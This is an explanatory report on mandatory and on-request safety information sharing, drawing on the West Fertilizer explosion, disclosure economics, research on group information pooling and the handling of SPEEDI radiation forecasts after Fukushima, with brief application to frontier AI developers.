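# Mandatory and on-request information sharing in emergencies and safety incidents

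## What a duty to share information consists of

Organisations that run hazardous systems hold information that other people need to prevent or respond to accidents. A chemical plant has records of what it stores, an airline has records of faults in its aircraft, and an AI company has the results of tests on its models. Organisations send some of this information because a rule requires them to, on a set date or after a specified event, and share some only when a regulator, a fire service or a member of the public asks.

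US law on chemical plants uses both methods, often for the same chemicals. Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in 1986, after gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. eCFR's *Hazardous Chemical Reporting* (2008), Part 370 of the federal environmental regulations, sets out the detailed rules on chemical inventories. A facility that held at least a threshold amount of a hazardous chemical during the previous calendar year must file an inventory by 1 March, without being asked, with the state emergency response commission, the local emergency planning committee and the fire department. The federal minimum is the Tier I form, which groups chemicals by type of hazard and gives their general location and amounts in broad ranges.

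The Tier II form is more useful to a firefighter because it names each chemical and describes how and where the plant stores it. Under the federal rule, a facility must submit this form only if one of the three bodies requests it, and has 30 days to do so. A facility may choose to file Tier II from the start, and some states require it every year. The planning committee can also request a safety data sheet that the facility has not yet sent, in which the manufacturer describes a chemical's hazards and how to fight a fire involving it. The facility again has 30 days to respond. The threshold for requests is zero, so they can cover stocks too small for the yearly form.

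Under a separate duty for accidents, a facility must notify the authorities of certain releases, and the regulations list what the notice must contain. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's guidance page *What emergency release information must be reported to a telephone operator?*, a carrier may report the required information about a release during transport to the 911 operator, since the carrier may not know the telephone numbers of the state and local bodies.

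EPA amended Part 370 in 2026. It had first published a direct final rule in November 2025 but withdrew it on 9 January 2026 after receiving adverse comment, according to EPA's *Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (Non-Section 313) Regulations and Amendments*. The final rule followed on 22 June, according to National Law Review's *EPA Conforms EPCRA Hazardous Chemical Inventory Reporting Requirements* (2026), and took effect on 21 August. It replaces 24 hazard categories with the 118 that US workplace safety rules already use, and facilities must report in the new categories from 1 January 2028. The changes described in Sidley's *EPA + OSHA* (2026), a law firm's summary, concern categories, definitions and wording, and none of them changes which information a facility must file and which it must provide on request.

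### The West Fertilizer explosion

On the evening of 17 April 2013, a fire broke out at the West Fertilizer Company, which blended and sold fertiliser in the town of West, Texas. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), the federal body that investigates chemical accidents, reports in *Chemical Safety Board to Vote on Final Report* (2016) that the fire heated about thirty tons of ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser, until it exploded. The blast killed 12 emergency responders and three members of the public, and injured more than 260 people.

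The company had reported its ammonium nitrate, but late. CSB obtained the company's Tier II forms for 2000 to 2012 and found that it had declared anhydrous ammonia, a toxic gas that it kept in pressure tanks, every year, but ammonium nitrate only on the 2012 form. CSB's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016) gives the reported stock of ammonium nitrate as 80,000 to 120,000 pounds, against a reporting threshold of 10,000.

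The fire department had the information on file, and some of the firefighters who went to the plant that evening knew that ammonium nitrate was there, but they did not expect it to explode. The department had held drills for an ammonia leak but not for an ammonium nitrate fire, and it had never inspected the plant with such a fire in mind. Part 370 entitled the department to inspect the plant and to be told the specific location of each hazardous chemical, but only upon request. CSB found that "no mechanism ensured" that drills or inspections took place. No federal agency regulates municipal fire departments in the United States, and whether a volunteer department plans for a particular site often depends on the department itself.

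The county's emergency plan did not help either, because West Fertilizer was missing from the annex that had to list every facility the Act regulates. The planning committee believed the company was exempt, because the Act excludes fertiliser that a retailer holds for sale to the final customer, and the county said the state commission had confirmed this reading. CSB considered the committee mistaken for two reasons. The company blended fertiliser as well as reselling it, and EPA treats chemicals meant for blending as reportable. The exemption also does not affect the separate duty to plan for "extremely hazardous substances", which include ammonia. Ammonium nitrate is not on that list, so the federal duty to plan for the site arose from the ammonia alone.

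It is uncertain how much a request for the safety data sheets would have changed. CSB found no record that the department consulted them during the fire. Of the sheets CSB compared that were current in April 2013, one told firefighters to flood the fire with water and did not mention distance, and another told them to do so "from a distance" without saying how far. After the explosion, the manufacturer that issued the first sheet rewrote it, and it now tells crews to leave a fully burning building alone and evacuate the area to a radius of at least half a mile.

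CSB compared West with two earlier fires. At Bryan, Texas, in 2009, someone told the firefighters that a welder had accidentally heated a bin of ammonium nitrate and that the chemical was smouldering. They let the building burn down, the authorities evacuated more than 80,000 residents, and nobody died. CSB thought the firefighters most likely made that decision because they knew about the chemical. One case cannot prove that the crew in West would have done the same, and CSB wrote only that a plan made in advance "might have" led them to stand down. In the other fire, at a construction site in Kansas City in 1988, a trailer of blasting explosives blew up and killed six firefighters. The fire department had no form on file at all, because the city's code did not require the city engineer to tell it about blasting permits. The city changed that rule immediately afterwards.

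### Definitions

The *holder* is the organisation that has the safety-relevant information, such as a plant operator, a manufacturer, a ministry or an AI developer. The *recipient* is the regulator, responder or affected party that could act on it.

*Mandatory reporting* is a duty to send specified information, without being asked, when a defined event happens or a set date arrives. The yearly chemical inventory is an example.

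*On-request sharing* means that the holder hands over information only after the recipient asks for it, whether or not the holder then has to answer. A facility must provide a Tier II form when asked, but its duty to answer other requests has limits. Under EPA's Risk Management Program, a separate set of accident-prevention rules, local planners can ask a plant for its accident history, parts of its incident investigation reports or its evaluations of past exercises. According to EPA's *Types of Information Relevant for Response Planning*, the operator must provide any of this information that local emergency planning needs. In each case, the planners must first work out what to ask for.

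*Voluntary sharing* means that the holder sends information without being asked and without a duty to do so. Two months before the explosion, West Fertilizer burned pallets and brush on its site without telling the local schools, and one school evacuated its pupils for about half an hour. A telephone call beforehand would have been voluntary sharing, unless some rule on burning required it. The school district afterwards asked for advance notice of future burns, so any notice it then received would have been sharing on request. Holders have reasons to wait until someone asks, even when a call would take almost no effort.

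A *near miss* is an event that caused no harm but could foreseeably have done so. If a valve sticks and a worker closes it by hand before any gas escapes, the plant has had a near miss. The event would not appear in a chemical inventory, which lists stocks, or in a release notice, because no gas escaped.

A *safe harbour* is a rule that limits the penalties or liability a reporter faces for what it reports. The term also covers rules that protect people who look for faults in someone else's product. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) favoured safe harbours for outside researchers who test AI models, arguing that these researchers can reveal more than the developers disclose.

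### The seven parts

Any duty to share safety information, in any industry, has to settle seven matters. The examples in the table come from the chemical-plant rules.

| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | Who must send the information | The owner or operator of the facility |
| Recipient | Who receives it | The state commission, the local planning committee and the fire department |
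| Trigger | Which event, finding or date sets the duty in motion, and above what threshold | The presence of 10,000 pounds of most hazardous chemicals, or of 500 pounds or less of an extremely hazardous one |
| Content | What the message must contain, and in what form | On Tier II: the chemical's name, amount, type of storage and location |
| Clock | How long the holder has, and from what moment | Three months from the discovery of significant new information to send a revised data sheet |
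| Protection for the reporter | What the holder need not fear from reporting | The holder can keep a chemical's location from the public, though not from the fire department |
| Follow-up by the recipient | What the recipient must do with the information | The planning committee must write an emergency response plan and review it every year |

A trigger's threshold determines which holders never have to report, and any figure will leave out some cases that matter. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". They advise lawmakers to state the outcome they want before picking a number, and to allow for later changes to both the number and what it measures. Exemptions have the same effect as a high threshold. In West, Texas, the planning committee misread the fertiliser exemption and left the plant out of the county's plan, even though the plant held at least eight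 times the reporting threshold of ammonium nitrate.

The usual difficulty with content is deciding how much detail to demand. The Tier II form is a *structured message*, a report whose items and order are fixed in advance. Its standard codes give amounts in ranges, such as 100,000 to 499,999 pounds. The plant does not have to make an exact count, and a fire crew can still see that the stock is large. But the crew cannot tell from the code whether the chemical will explode, which is what they needed to know in West.

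A deadline can run from when an event occurs, when the holder discovers it, or when the holder confirms it. The Act's planning rules include a deadline of the first kind. eCFR's *If this subpart applies to my facility, what information must I provide* requires a facility to notify the state commission and the local committee within 60 days of the day it first comes under those rules. The three-month deadline for a revised data sheet runs from discovery, so it never starts for an operator that does not look.

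The protections Part 370 gives facilities mostly concern business secrets. A facility may withhold a chemical's name as a trade secret if it justifies the claim to EPA and gives the general class of chemical instead. It has no similar protection for errors, since a company official must certify under penalty of law that the inventory is true, accurate and complete.

Follow-up is the easiest part for lawmakers to leave out, because the duty looks complete once the holder has filed. After the West Fertilizer explosion, CSB made two recommendations about follow-up, neither of which would have added to the form the company filed. In *West Fertilizer Explosion and Fire*, CSB asked EPA to issue guidance every year on how emergency responders should use the inventory forms and data sheets in training, drills and planning. In the other recommendation, included in its *Recommendation Status Change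 Summary*, CSB asked for standard procedures for planning ahead at sites that store hazardous materials such as ammonium nitrate.

### Frontier developers, agents and evaluations

The same seven parts apply to artificial intelligence, where the holder is usually the company that built the system. Bommasani and colleagues describe *foundation models* as general-purpose systems that take large amounts of data and computing power to produce and can then support many different applications. The most capable are *frontier models*, and a *frontier developer* is a company that trains them. The laws that now require some AI companies to report incidents define "frontier developer" by the computing power used. An *AI agent* is a model that uses tools such as a web browser or a command line to work through a task in many steps with little human direction. A *model evaluation* is a test of what a model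 can do and how it behaves, and *evaluation data* are the results and records of these tests. Developers run many of these tests before release, so evaluation data, like a chemical inventory, can exist well before any accident.

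## Why holders of safety information wait to be asked

Some economists have argued that holders of safety information will disclose it without a duty to do so, as long as the law punishes lies. The argument is valid, but its assumptions often fail for hazardous systems. In the economists' account, holders with good results have a reason to publish them, so recipients can assume that anyone who stays silent has something to hide.

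### The argument that no duty is needed

Grossman (1981) explained the reasoning with a box of apples in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. The box holds up to 100 apples, and buyers know that the seller knows how many are inside. The seller may print any true statement on the box, or nothing. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. They assume an unlabeled box is empty. A vague label never earns a better price, so the seller states the exact number. Grossman credits the economist Paul Milgrom, whose own paper appeared in 1981, with a game-theoretic version of the argument.

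The same reasoning applies to hazards. Suppose plants fall into five hazard levels, from 1 (safest) to 5 (most dangerous), with equal numbers at each. Each plant's operator knows its level and wants the recipient to believe that it is low. If an operator doesn't disclose the level, the recipient assumes that it equals the average of all undisclosed levels.

| Step | Levels still silent | Level the recipient assumes | Levels that now gain by disclosing |
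|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 4, 5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | None |

Each time the safer plants disclose, the average among the silent ones gets worse, which gives the safest of those remaining a reason to disclose too. In the end only the most dangerous plants stay silent, so the recipient knows that any silent plant is one of them. Economists call this *unravelling*. It happens in the recipient's reasoning and need not take any time. The buyers in Grossman's model, for example, have never dealt with the seller before.

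In Grossman's setting, a duty to disclose adds nothing to a law against lying. This result requires that the recipient can check a statement at almost no cost, knows that the holder has the information, and draws the right conclusion from silence. Where statements are too costly to make or check, Grossman showed that a warranty can replace them. Car buyers cannot easily check how well a car is built, but they can see whether it breaks down, and they conclude that it is poor if the seller offers less than full compensation for a breakdown. The operator of a hazardous plant could also promise to pay for all the harm it causes, but that promise is worth little to people whom an accident would kill.

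Grossman's argument also depends on the holder losing something when the recipient thinks badly of it. Buyers can punish a silent seller by paying less. A fire department or a school near a chemical plant buys nothing from the plant, so the plant loses nothing, whatever either concludes from its silence. A regulator that can refuse a licence is more like Grossman's buyer.

### When the recipient cannot tell whether data exist

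Recipients often do not know whether a holder has any information to disclose. For example, an outsider may be unable to tell whether an AI developer has run a particular evaluation. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied this problem in company finance, asking why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose disclosure would affect their company's share price but not its earnings. In his model, a manager may have learned nothing, so investors cannot treat silence as the worst possible news. Managers with bad news can therefore stay silent and be mistaken for uninformed ones.

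A worked example shows how much hiding this allows. Let *v* be the safety quality of a system, spread evenly between 0 (most dangerous) and 1 (safest). The holder has no data with probability *p*. The recipient rates each holder at its best estimate of *v*, and the holder wants the highest possible rating. A holder with data therefore discloses it only if *v* is above some threshold *t*.

To find *t*, consider who the silent holders are. A proportion *p* of all holders have no data, and their average quality is 1/2. A further proportion (1 − *p*)*t* have data but are hiding a result below *t*, and their average quality is *t*/2. The recipient's estimate for a silent holder is the average over both groups:

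[*p*/2 + (1 − *p*)*t*²/2] / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*t*]

A holder whose quality is exactly *t* must do equally well by speaking or staying silent, so this estimate has to equal *t*. Rearranging gives

(1 − *p*)*t*²/2 + *pt* − *p*/2 = 0

and the positive solution is *t* = √*p* / (1 + √*p*).

If half of all holders have no data (*p* = 0.5), *t* is about 0.41, so the most dangerous 41% of the holders with data stay silent. If only one in ten has no data, *t* is about 0.24, so the most dangerous 24% stay silent even though a recipient can be 90% sure that any given holder has data. *t* falls to zero only when *p* is zero, as in Grossman's argument.

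The recipient's estimate is right on average, but too low for holders without data and too high for those hiding results. With *p* = 0.5, the recipient rates every silent holder at 0.41, although the average quality is 0.5 among holders without data and 0.21 among those hiding results. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, found the same two errors in a model of consumer markets. Customers may buy too much of a product whose maker is hiding a risk, and too little of one whose maker has never tested it.

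### What a request changes

A holder asked a general question, such as whether it has any safety concerns, can still withhold what it knows by deciding that it is not a concern. A specific question makes this harder. If a regulator asks whether a company has tested a valve at low temperature and what the results were, the company can hand over the results, say that it has none, or refuse to answer.

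If companies face no penalty for a false answer, one with bad results will say that it ran no test. A company that really ran no test will say the same, so the recipient learns nothing from the reply and the threshold stays at 0.41.

Now suppose the law punishes false answers heavily. A company with bad results can no longer safely deny having them, and refusing to answer shows the recipient that it has results. The five-level argument therefore applies again, and any company with better than the worst results hands them over. Companies without data also gain, because the recipient can believe them and rates them at 0.5 instead of 0.41.

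The example also shows how large the penalty has to be. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of detection, measured on the same scale as the rating. With *p* = 0.5 and an expected penalty of 0.2, only holders with a quality below about 0.23 still lie. With an expected penalty of 0.5, nobody lies. If all the others tell the truth, the recipient rates a holder that reports no data at 0.5, so even the most dangerous holder can gain no more than 0.5 by lying. If inspectors catch only half as many lies, the fine must double to have the same effect.

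A request from the state carries more force than one from a resident or a customer. Polinsky and Shavell point out that the state can compel testimony under oath and issue subpoenas backed by criminal penalties. They assume that a private auditor could not certify that a company has no data about a risk, because the auditor could not find out whether it had any.

Hiding information is also harder when others can find out that the holder has it. Dye, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, studied investors who have some chance of learning whether a company has received information. The higher that chance, the worse news must be before a company withholds it. A public register of planned tests could therefore put pressure on holders even if it contained no results, since recipients would know which results to ask for.

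### Whether a duty to disclose reduces testing

The main economic argument against mandatory disclosure is that holders may respond by learning less. In the example above, with *p* = 0.5, a holder that has not tested gets a rating of 0.41 under voluntary disclosure. If it tests, it can publish a good result and keep quiet about a bad one, which raises its average rating by about 0.17. Under mandatory disclosure, the recipient rates an untested holder at 0.5, and a tested one also gets 0.5 on average, because good and bad results cancel out. A holder that cares only about its rating would therefore pay for a test under voluntary disclosure but never under mandatory disclosure.

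Polinsky and Shavell modeled companies that set their own prices. Each company makes a different product, does not know at first how much harm the product will cause, and can find out at a cost that varies from company to company. Customers can see neither the harm nor whether the company has investigated it. Testing benefits a company even under mandatory disclosure, because the company can adjust its price to the result. The benefit is always greater under voluntary disclosure, because a company that tests can conceal bad results, and a company that does not test suffers because customers suspect it of concealing them.

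More companies test when disclosure is voluntary because they can withhold bad results, so customers hear only the good ones. Mandatory disclosure gives customers everything the companies find but reduces the number that test. Polinsky and Shavell proved that either system can be better for society, depending on the costs of testing and the range of possible harms, but they could not find a simple condition for which is better. Voluntary disclosure can be better partly because companies usually test too little when they must disclose the results. When demand is linear, the company receives only half of what society gains from the information.

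The result depends on the liability rules. It holds when companies are not liable for harm. It also holds under a negligence rule, because companies in the model take the care the law requires and so never pay damages. Under strict liability, where companies must compensate all harm however much care they took, customers do not need to know the risk, and the two systems have the same effect. If customers can take precautions, strict liability even gives a company a reason to publish bad results, because careful customers reduce the harm it must pay for.

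The regulator also cannot tell how much testing is worthwhile. Polinsky and Shavell write that if it could control testing perfectly, it should simply require disclosure. Existing rules control testing to some extent. US manufacturers must test bicycle brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, though not for a heavier one, and must test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, though not for longer.

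Earlier work was more favourable to mandatory disclosure. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that voluntary disclosure gives people too strong an incentive to gather information, and that requiring sellers to disclose is socially desirable. Only buyers may need to be free to stay silent, as when a mining company surveys land before making an offer. This result assumes that sellers and buyers know equally little before anyone investigates. According to *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, if owners already know more than buyers, mandatory disclosure no longer produces the best outcome, and voluntary disclosure sometimes does better. Operators of hazardous systems usually know more about them than regulators or neighbours, so this exception is relevant to them.

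These results come from models, and none of them measures how much testing any real disclosure law has prevented. The argument also applies more strongly to some kinds of information than to others. In 1978 the legal scholar Anthony Kronman observed that the law tends to let people keep to themselves what they learned through a deliberate and costly search, but not what they came across casually. An operator learns of an explosion without looking for one, so a duty to report explosions gives it little reason to look less. Test results exist only if the holder pays for the test. Near misses fall in between, because a plant can record very few of them by not checking. A law can deal with the problem for voluntary tests by requiring the test as well as the disclosure.

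### How people interpret silence

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether real people draw the right conclusion from silence, as recipients do in the models. In their experiment, a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to a receiver or send nothing, but could not misstate it. The receiver guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher one. Receivers knew that the sender always had a number, whereas in Dye's model silence can mean that the sender has no information. If everyone reasoned as Grossman assumed, receivers would guess 1 when the sender sent nothing.

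Senders showed the high numbers and withheld the low ones. Their beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average and closely matched how much they withheld. Many receivers were not sceptical enough when they saw nothing, so staying silent with a low number was a sensible choice. In the five-level example, if the recipient assumed that a silent plant was at level 3.5 instead of 5, plants at levels 4 and 5 would both do better by saying nothing.

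The receivers made this mistake when they did not get repeated feedback, and recipients of safety information rarely get any feedback. A fire department that has never seen a serious fire at a site has had no chance to find out what the operator's silence meant, and may first learn this from an accident.

### Silence without a motive

Information can also stay with one person when nobody wants to hide it. In the standard experiment on this, *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), groups of four students chose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. There were 16 facts about each candidate. Candidate A had eight positive facts, B and C had four each, and all three had four negative ones. In some groups, every member read all the facts. In the others, each member read all four of A's negative facts but only two of the eight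 positive ones, so A looked poor to each of them, although the group as a whole had every fact. Stasser and Titus warned all participants that other members might have information they lacked.

Of the 18 groups whose members had read everything, 83% chose candidate A, compared with only 18% of the 38 groups with divided information. Discussion tended to strengthen the mistake. In one version, in which the divided information favoured candidate B, support for B rose from 61% of members before the discussion to 75% afterwards. All seven groups that chose A with divided information included at least two members who preferred A before the discussion.

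Stasser and Titus gave two reasons. People mostly mention facts that support what they already think, and a fact that several people know has more chances to come up. If each of four members has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four will come up about 76% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact known to only one. The researchers did not record the conversations but inferred their content from what members remembered afterwards, so this part of the evidence is indirect.

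Later studies confirmed the pattern. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies in which members had to pool their information to find the best option. Groups with divided information were about eight times less likely to find it than fully informed groups. Mentioning more of the unshared information helped groups most. In *Information pooling* (1998), Winquist and Larson asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. Members talked more about the facts they all had, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of the decision.

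Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011), in *Process gains in group decision making*, also concluded that the main obstacle was that groups exchanged too little information overall, not that they preferred shared facts. They added that some groups failed to find the best option even when nothing went wrong in the discussion. Knowing about the ammonium nitrate was also not enough for the firefighters in West, Texas.

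Most of this evidence comes from small laboratory groups whose members sat in one room and had nothing to lose by speaking. Safety information usually has to pass between organisations, where people may not know whom to tell and may need permission to do so, so they probably share information no better than the laboratory groups did.

### Which remedy fits which silence

A holder that fears liability will weigh the risk of reporting against the risk of being caught hiding something. Lawmakers can shift that balance by penalising omissions or by creating a safe harbour, as aviation regulators do for certain reports. Concern for reputation can also discourage disclosure, because a company that voluntarily publishes its incidents can look worse than competitors that had more of them and said nothing. A duty that covers every company in the industry removes much of this disadvantage, because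 the public can then compare the companies' records fairly.

Penalties do little when the holder's staff do not realise that a fact matters to someone else. A law can tell them in advance what the recipient needs by naming the events that must be reported and listing what the report must contain. A request tells them after the event, and in these cases it can work without any threat because the holder was not trying to hide anything. *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, a psychology blog's summary of the research, recommends asking people to recall relevant facts before a meeting and telling members about each other's areas of expertise. It also reports that groups whose members disagree share more, although Stasser and Titus found no such benefit when they gave members conflicting preferences at the start. For safety agencies, the equivalent of knowing each other's expertise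 would be an up-to-date list of which organisation holds which data.

Sometimes a holder doesn't share information because it assumes another body will. This is a particular risk when several public bodies are involved, as with the Japanese ministries that held radiation forecasts in 2011. The remedy is to require one named holder to send the information, and to bar it from relying on someone else's report unless the recipient confirms that the report arrived.

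A holder may also delay because it is still checking the facts. This caution is reasonable because a false alarm can cause harm, but the recipient may need the information before the checks are complete. A law can require a short first notice that identifies any unconfirmed facts, followed by a full report. The deadline for the first notice should be counted from discovery, because a holder that controls its own investigation could otherwise postpone the deadline by delaying confirmation.

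The recipient often cannot tell whether a holder is checking carefully or stalling. A fixed deadline makes the distinction less important, because both holders must report by the same date. But having a deadline does not mean that holders should have to report everything. Even group members who had read all the facts remembered fewer of the winning candidate's weaknesses after the discussion than before it, and Stasser and Titus suspected that these members had received more information than they could handle. A regulator that receives thousands of trivial reports may likewise overlook the serious ones.

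## Fukushima 2011: radiation forecasts that did not reach evacuees

When the Fukushima Dai-ichi nuclear plant lost power on 11 March 2011, a Japanese rule already required the science ministry to predict where radioactive material would travel and send the results to a list of public bodies without waiting for a request. The ministry had forecasts from the first afternoon, but nobody used them to plan an evacuation, and the public first saw results on 23 March.

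### How SPEEDI was meant to work

SPEEDI, the System for Prediction of Environmental Emergency Dose Information, is a computer model that combines the amount of radioactive material escaping from a plant with the weather and the terrain to map the concentration in the air and the dose that people would receive. The most detailed account of its use in 2011 comes from ICANPS, the investigation committee that the Japanese government set up after the accident. The account is in a chapter titled *Emergency Response Measures Primarily Implemented outside the Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Power Station*, published in the interim report of December 2011 and updated under the same title for the final report of July 2012.

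Under the government's emergency manual, the plant's operator, TEPCO, supplied reactor data to a second computer system, which estimated how much radioactive material was escaping. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), had to activate that system and pass the estimate to the science ministry. The Nuclear Safety Technology Center then ran SPEEDI on the ministry's instructions. The ministry had to send the results to NISA, the prefectures concerned, the Nuclear Safety Commission (which advised the government) and the Off-site Center, a local emergency headquarters near the plant. The manual did not list the towns or the Prime Minister's Office as recipients. The ministry, NISA and the Commission could also order calculations based on their own assumptions.

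After the earthquake, SPEEDI had no estimate of the release. TEPCO had not connected a relay device at the plant to a generator or a battery (the battery cable had turned out to be too short four months earlier), and the government's data line failed later that afternoon. SPEEDI's operators therefore assumed a release of one becquerel per hour, a minute amount. Such a forecast cannot give a dose, but it shows which way the material will drift and where it will be most concentrated.

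The Commission's monitoring guideline explained how to run SPEEDI without release data. But according to ICANPS's *Wrap-up and Recommendations*, the final report's closing chapter, the responsible bodies had never agreed whether such results could guide an evacuation. Many of the officials believed the results could not be used this way.

### Where the forecasts went

ICANPS traced five groups of SPEEDI results.

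| Forecast | Who ordered it | Who received it | When the public saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly, from 11 March, assuming one becquerel per hour | Science ministry | NISA, the Commission, the Off-site Center, Fukushima Prefecture and a research agency | By 3 May |
| 38 runs with other assumed releases, 12–16 March | Science ministry | The ministry's own emergency centre; NISA and the Commission received some | By 3 May |
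| 45 runs with other assumed releases, 11–15 March | NISA | Teams in NISA's emergency centre; the Prime Minister's Office and the Off-site Center received the first set | By 3 May |
| One run, on the night of 12 March | The Commission | Its members, its advisers and some of its staff | By 3 May |
| Doses estimated from radiation measurements, from 17 March | The Commission | The Prime Minister's Office | First results on 23 March |

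Broken communication links delayed even the hourly forecasts. The Nuclear Safety Technology Center had to fax them to the Off-site Center by satellite telephone, and Fukushima Prefecture's head office began to receive them by email only on the night of 12 March. The prefecture's monitoring centre asked for them and got one email, at about 23:00 on 11 March. The centre used the forecasts to plan where to measure radiation, and was the only recipient that ICANPS found to have used them. The others thought a forecast without real doses was no basis for practical measures.

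One of NISA's forecasts, a prediction for the first reactor, reached the agency's staff at the Prime Minister's Office shortly after 01:30 on 12 March, and they gave it to officials of the Cabinet Secretariat. NISA warned in an attached message that the forecast was unreliable because it used an assumed release size. The officials treated the forecast as reference material and did not report it to the prime minister, Naoto Kan. Yukio Edano, the government's chief spokesman, later confirmed that a fax had arrived and that neither he nor Kan had been told, according to The Japan Times' *Crisis center kept in dark on SPEEDI data* (2011). *NISA left prime minister in the dark as Fukushima crisis developed* reported that NISA did not send the office another SPEEDI result, produced at 06:07 the same morning.

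The manual assumed that the Off-site Center would work, but the facility had few means of communication and was inside the evacuation zone from the morning of 12 March. Kan, his ministers and their advisers therefore set the evacuation zones themselves, in rooms away from the crisis centre where ministries delivered their information. Nobody asked the science ministry's leaders to attend, and ICANPS found that SPEEDI never came up in those discussions.

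At a meeting on 16 March, Edano tried to settle who was responsible for radiation data. The science ministry would collect and publish measurements, the Commission would evaluate them, and the emergency headquarters would act on them. Nobody mentioned SPEEDI. Later that day the ministry's leaders decided that evaluating measurements included running SPEEDI and publishing its results, so they told the Commission orally that this was now its job and sent over two operators. According to ICANPS, the Commission used the operators but did not understand that it had taken over the system. Each body could therefore believe that the other was responsible for publishing the results.

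### Information nobody asked for

Kan told parliament on 17 June 2011, "I had no idea what sort of information was available." His office said he and his top advisers neither asked for the forecasts nor received them, according to an Associated Press story carried by 6abc. He had led a nuclear drill the year before in which officials tested SPEEDI, but he admitted he did not understand how the system worked or how valuable its data were.

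Kan's testimony shows the main limit of on-request sharing, which is that a recipient must know or at least suspect that information exists before asking for it. He had the authority to demand any forecast the government held, but he did not know there was one.

The same thing happened with TEPCO's video link to the plant. Officials in NISA's emergency centre complained that TEPCO was slow to provide information, although four or five TEPCO employees were stationed in the room. Hardly anyone there knew that TEPCO's head office could talk to the plant by video, so the officials did not ask for a terminal or send staff to the head office. Kan's team discovered the link when they went there on 15 March.

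Residents were even less likely to ask. Kazushige Takahashi had assumed that the authorities would issue instructions if there was any danger, as he said in *Without SPEEDI, residents fled in direction of radiation*. He later learned that he and his family had gone toward the radioactive material.

Sending information unasked did not always help either. On the morning of 13 March the Commission faxed NISA's emergency centre, advising that people with radioactive contamination above a set level should take iodine tablets, which protect the thyroid. The Commission's liaison officer received the fax, thought it was too late to change the plan, and did not share it with the medical team. The Commission learned of his view but did nothing more, reasoning that it was an advisory body and had given its advice. ICANPS criticised it for a lack of responsibility. A duty to confirm that the decision-maker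 had received the advice might have prevented this failure, whereas a duty to send it would not have.

### Forecasts that officials withheld

By 15 March reporters knew about SPEEDI and were pressing the science ministry to publish the system's predictions. That day the ministry's three most senior politicians received a briefing that included a calculation assuming the reactors released all their radioactive material at once. The calculation showed highly radioactive clouds moving over the Tohoku region in the north-east.

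Accounts of the briefing differ. According to The Japan Times, an internal ministry document dated 19 March records a decision that the predictions "could by no means be released to the public". A ministry official called the document inaccurate and denied that the politicians had made any such decision. Kan Suzuki, then the vice minister, said that publishing an estimate of a total release could have caused panic. ICANPS quoted a participant's worry about "unnecessary confusion" in its interim report, but removed the remark from its final report after others who were present effectively denied it. ICANPS concluded that participants made no concrete decision at the meeting.

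The evidence for deliberate withholding in April is stronger. After someone requested the forecasts under Japan's information disclosure law, the ministry, NISA and the Commission spent several weeks agreeing on a policy. They would release the hourly forecasts to people who applied, and the Commission's dose estimates once it judged them reliable. They would withhold the runs based on other assumptions, on the grounds that these would confuse people. By late April they had published only the dose estimates. On 25 April they asked Edano to approve the policy, and he ordered them to publish everything.

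Officials had some reason to withhold the worst-case calculation, since it described an event that had not happened and would have needed careful explanation. This reason did not apply to the hourly forecasts, which stayed unpublished just as long.

The ministry treated SPEEDI results as reliable enough for some purposes. It used them to choose where to measure radiation and gave them to US forces, according to The Japan Times' editorial *SPEEDI report deepens suspicions* (2012). Free Press, a news site, dates the handover to 14 March and quotes an official as saying the aim was to get American help with the relief effort.

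### The US radiation maps

If doubts about accuracy had been the main obstacle to sharing the forecasts, measured data should have been shared sooner. US aircraft measured radiation around the plant from 17 March. *Japanese Authorities Sat on Data Showing Radiation Spread* (Tsukimori, 2012) reports that people about 25 km north-west of the plant, where some evacuees were heading, would have received the annual permitted dose within eight hours. RTTNews gives the highest readings as 125 microsieverts per hour, or one millisievert in eight hours.

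The US embassy emailed maps to Japan's Foreign Ministry on 18 and 20 March. The Foreign Ministry forwarded them to NISA and the science ministry, but neither passed them to the Prime Minister's Office, according to *Government ignored U.S. radiation monitoring data in days after 3/11*. At NISA, somebody put a map on a whiteboard in the emergency centre. *NISA admits it was negligent, apologizes for shoddy management* reported that the group handling evacuations worked in the same centre but never received it.

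ICANPS gave a more favourable account of the science ministry, finding that the United States had reportedly asked Japan to keep the maps confidential. On 21 March the ministry asked for permission to publish them and had the Foreign Ministry send them to the Commission, and the US Department of Energy published them a day or two later. The delay lasted only days, but people were still deciding where to go during that time. The US request also does not explain why NISA failed to show the map to colleagues in its own building. Edano, by then industry minister, apologised in June 2012 for the government's failure to share or use the maps properly.

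### The Meteorological Agency's projections

The Japan Meteorological Agency made its own predictions at the request of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It modelled how radioactive iodine would spread over three days, again from an assumed release of one becquerel, and sent the results to the IAEA but did not publish them in Japan. According to The Japan Times, the agency regarded them as reference material for the IAEA and feared that the public would misunderstand the threat. Edano told the agency that it should have published them sooner, with an explanation, and it released them on 5 April.

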